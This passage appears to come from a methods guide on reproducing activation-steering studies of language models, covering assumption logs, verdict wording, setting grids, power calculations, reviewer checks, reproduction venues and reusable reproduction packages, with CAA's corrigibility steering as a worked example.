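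| Layer numbering | From 0 | Convention of the team's software | From 1 | 0.56 |
| Test questions | 50 drawn at random | The paper gives the number of questions | Four other random draws | 0.56 to 0.63 |
| Version of GPT-4 as judge | Oldest version still available | Closest to the date of the paper | An open-weight judge | Open-ended: 1.8 |
| Temperature for open-ended answers | 0 | Makes runs easier to repeat | 0.7, with five samples | Open-ended: 2.0 |
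| Numerical precision | 16-bit | Fits on the team's GPU | None | Unknown |
| Threshold for poor text | None; no claim about coefficients beyond ±1 | The paper gives no measurable threshold | None | Outside the narrowed claim |

The vector's length matters far more than anything else the team tested. The rows with small effects are worth keeping so that the next team doesn't have to run the same tests. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry for precision, because readers can see from it that the team didn't check. A real log should also include the date of each choice and whether the team had seen any scores by then.

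### Wording the verdict

The team should decide what will count as success before the main run. In this example, a test succeeds if the score rises with the coefficient and the gap is at least half the published one, which means at least 0.36 for multiple choice and 1.2 for open-ended answers (illustrative thresholds). Success on both tests counts as "reproduced" and success on one as "partly reproduced". Here are model verdicts for three possible outcomes, again with illustrative numbers for the new results:

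- Reproduced: "New code, written from the paper with the eight assumptions in the log, reproduced the corrigibility effect. The gap was 0.59 for multiple choice (published: 0.71) and 2.1 for open-ended answers (published: 2.4). The multiple-choice effect almost disappears if the vector has length 1."
- Partly reproduced: "The multiple-choice effect reproduced, with a gap of 0.59 (published: 0.71). The open-ended effect did not, with a gap of 0.4 (published: 2.4). The judge model may differ from the original, and this study can't separate that explanation from a weaker effect."
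- Not recovered under the stated assumptions: "Neither effect appeared under the main settings. The largest multiple-choice gap in 12 combinations of vector length, first steered token and layer numbering was 0.06. The test would probably have detected a true gap of 0.10. This study did not use the original code, and the effect may exist under other settings."

"Refuted" would require much stronger evidence, such as the scoring mistake that da Silva and colleagues found behind part of DoLa's original gain.

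A team can reproduce an effect without matching its size. To test for a match, Wang and colleagues use five independent runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation s. A published score is compatible if it lies within

x̄ ± the larger of 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5) and 1% of x̄

This is a 95% prediction interval for one more run, with a minimum width. Suppose the five draws of test questions in the example give gaps of 0.56, 0.58, 0.59, 0.61 and 0.63. The interval runs from 0.51 to 0.68, so the published 0.71 falls just outside it. The team can say it reproduced the effect at a somewhat smaller size. The interval is only approximate because random draws from the same question set overlap. Noisier runs make it wider, so a match is weaker evidence when s is large.

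### Reporting a grid of plausible settings

The log changes one setting at a time, which can miss interactions. A grid tests every combination of the plausible values. With three vector lengths, two starting tokens and two ways of numbering the layers, the team needs 12 runs. These are the multiple-choice gaps (all illustrative):

| Length of the vector | From 0, starting at the tag | From 0, starting at the answer | From 1, starting at the tag | From 1, starting at the answer |
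|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over behaviours | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Raw | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

It is more useful to report that every combination with the average or raw length reaches the threshold of 0.36, and none with length 1 does, than to report only that 8 of the 12 combinations reach it. The share of successes depends on which values the team chose to try, so it isn't the probability that the original claim is true. If the team had also tried a length of 0.5, the share would probably have dropped to 8 of 16 without any new evidence against the paper.

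The team should report the whole grid, or at least the lowest, middle and highest values, and mark the combination it had chosen in advance. If the main run fails but another combination succeeds, the team needs to test that combination on new questions before calling the result reproduced.

Some grids of settings are too large to print in full. Donnelly and colleagues tested 33 settings for each of five steering directions, in both directions of change, for a total of 330 combinations. They printed the best setting for each case and, for the steering direction they went on to use, some neighbouring settings. The rest of a grid like this can go in a repository.

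### The smallest effect a test could detect

Readers can learn little from a null result unless they know how small an effect the experiment could have detected. An early version of Jacopin's newline test used one poem and 20 generated lines per condition. With almost no rhymes of the new kind at baseline, it could not have detected anything below 40%. After a reviewer asked for this calculation, Jacopin ran a larger test with up to 720 lines per condition.

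For the larger test, Jacopin reports the smallest share of redirected lines whose confidence interval would lie entirely above the baseline's:

| Model and transcoder | Lines per condition | Baseline | Smallest detectable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | 720 | 0 | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 540 | 0 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 180 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | 720 | 21 | 6.1% |

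The two Gemma experiments had the same number of lines, but the smallest effect the second could detect was much larger than in the first, because the model sometimes produced the new rhyme without steering. All four experiments could easily have detected an effect like the 70% that Lindsey and colleagues reported for Claude, but none could rule out an effect below 1%.

These limits apply to the observed share. If the true share were exactly at the limit, random variation would put about half of all experiments below it. For averages such as CAA's scores, a common rule of thumb gives the true effect that a test would detect 80% of the time:

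smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × s / √n

The smallest change that a test has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level is about 2.8s/√n, where n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the change per question. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the chance of detection. With 50 questions and an illustrative s of 0.25, the smallest detectable change is 0.10. That is small enough for corrigibility, where a coefficient of 1 raised the published score by 0.27, but much too large for sycophancy in the 13B model, where the published change was 0.03. Detecting a change of 0.03 would take about 545 questions.

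Nasvytis did no power calculation because the original study had fixed the number of problems at 500. The calculation would still have been useful, because a test of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, and the published difference between the base model and the hybrid was 3 points.

If a steering vector comes from training instead of averaging, the report should give the number of trained vectors as well as the number of questions, because more questions don't compensate for too few training runs. Modgil's three successes in five models are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%, and eight successes in ten would still leave a range of 44% to 97%. In one of Modgil's earlier studies, the models used during development passed a threshold of 0.20 with a difference of 0.26, but newly trained models reached only 0.15 on the same test data.

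### Checklists and checks by reviewers

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, which authors complete when they submit a paper. A checklist reminds authors to report common settings, but general questions can miss details that matter for steering. For example, researchers who list the layer and the coefficient could truthfully say that they report their hyperparameters, even if they leave out the length of the steering vector.

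Promises to release code are another weak point. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet observe that reviewers sometimes give credit for such promises, although it is easy to find repositories still marked "code coming soon" after more than a year. If a checklist accepts a promise as a "yes", that answer can be true at submission and readers may still end up with no code to run. The same researchers surveyed five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found public code for about 40% to 50% of papers, depending on the venue, and the share fell at all five in 2025.

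They don't expect conferences to make code compulsory soon, so they propose checks that need less material. Authors would first submit the logs of their main experiments, and reviewers would compare them with the paper. At a later stage, authors would also submit their models' outputs and the script that scores them, and a reviewer would rerun the script. The conference would publish a rating for each paper. Authors could ask for an exemption, for example because their data are private, but would have to justify it.

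In a trial, five experienced reviewers took about 5 minutes to check a short scoring script and 45 minutes to an hour to check a longer one. The sample is small, but the time seems manageable compared with a full review.

This scheme would suit steering papers, because their outputs are usually short texts and scores. Some work based on AxBench is unclear about whether it averages ratings before or after taking the harmonic mean. Saved judge ratings and a scoring script would let reviewers find out, even if the judge model were no longer available. However, the check covers only the last step of the experiment. It would not reveal an unreported normalisation step, and reviewers could catch a scoring mistake like DoLa's only by reading the script closely. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet also acknowledge that authors could forge the files.

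### Venues for reproduction studies

Researchers have more reason to write up a reproduction if they can publish it. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a reproducibility challenge in 2026 with submissions due on 31 July. Its four themes were stronger baselines, ablations, generalisation and evaluation, and it explicitly welcomed negative results. None of the themes covers whether a paper's description is enough by itself to reproduce the results, so an assumption log would have to be part of a study with another main purpose.

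Jacopin submitted an early version of the rhyming study to this challenge. The reviewers' comments led to the power calculation, the random controls at each token position, and more cautious conclusions. Jacopin says the larger test also revealed that steering at the newline makes the line begin with the injected word. This is only one case, but it shows that reviewers can improve a reproduction considerably.

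The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge became an official track of the main NeurIPS conference in 2026. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires a study to be accepted first by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and the accepted papers are part of the programme in Sydney from 6 to 13 December. Confirmations, partial replications and failures are eligible. The call recommends storing code in an archive that gives it a permanent identifier, which would have prevented the uncertainty about which commit produced CAA's tables.

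The track covers claims published from 2025 onwards. CAA appeared at ACL in 2024, so a reimplementation of it would qualify only as part of a study of newer papers. AxBench and most steering methods that build on CAA are recent enough.

### Packaging the solution for the next team

ReproBridge is meant to save the next team from solving the same problems again. Its packages contain repaired code, setup instructions, scripts that launch each experiment, and a guide that explains the choices. Wang and colleagues tested the packages on 1,029 published results from 36 papers at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference. Four AI models tried to reproduce the results from either the original code or the packages.

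Average success rose from 76.4% with the original code to 92.6% with the packages. The weakest model gained 23.2 points and the strongest 5.5. On a subset of 12 papers, removing only the written guide lowered one model's success from 93.0% to 89.2%, which suggests that explanations help even when the code already works. That comparison used a single run per condition, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

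These rates don't apply to machine learning in general. The researchers began with 1,463 results and kept only those for which human runs had agreed with the published number. They also excluded papers that lacked usable code or depended on closed models. The packages can also pass on mistakes. Across the four models, 813 failures became successes, but 136 successes became failures, some of which may come from wrong choices in the package.

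The most useful time to build such a package for a steering paper is before submission, when the authors can still correct the text. If an agent has to guess the length of the vector, the method section needs a sentence stating it. The agent should not see the code during this check.

### Cost, page limits and proprietary models

A team can reasonably decline to test every assumption because of the cost, but cost is a much weaker reason not to list them. CAA vectors need little computation, and Jacopin and Modgil each worked on a single consumer graphics card. A team with little money can test the two or three settings most likely to affect the results and write "not tested" beside the rest. Paid judge models are more expensive. A team that can't afford to judge every answer can score the answers with a parser and send a random sample to the judge to estimate the parser's error.

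Each ReproBridge package costs about $140 in model use, not counting GPU time. The researchers estimate that a package saves that much in model costs only after 8 to 13 further reproductions. Few papers are reproduced that often, so the better reason to make a package is that more reproductions succeed with one.

Page limits explain why many details end up only in the code, but authors can still publish a full log in an appendix or repository. The main text then has to include the settings the method needs to work and refer to the rest. Donnelly and colleagues do this in one sentence that gives the steered layers, the strengths and the data used to choose them, and refers to the detailed tables.

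Proprietary models are the hardest case. A company may have good reasons to withhold its weights, but it can usually publish the unsteered scores, the steering strength relative to the activation norm, the number of features it tried and the full set of steered outputs. Outsiders could then choose comparable settings on an open model and check the scoring. They could not confirm that the outputs came from the stated intervention unless the company ran the experiment on request or gave an outside team supervised access to the model.
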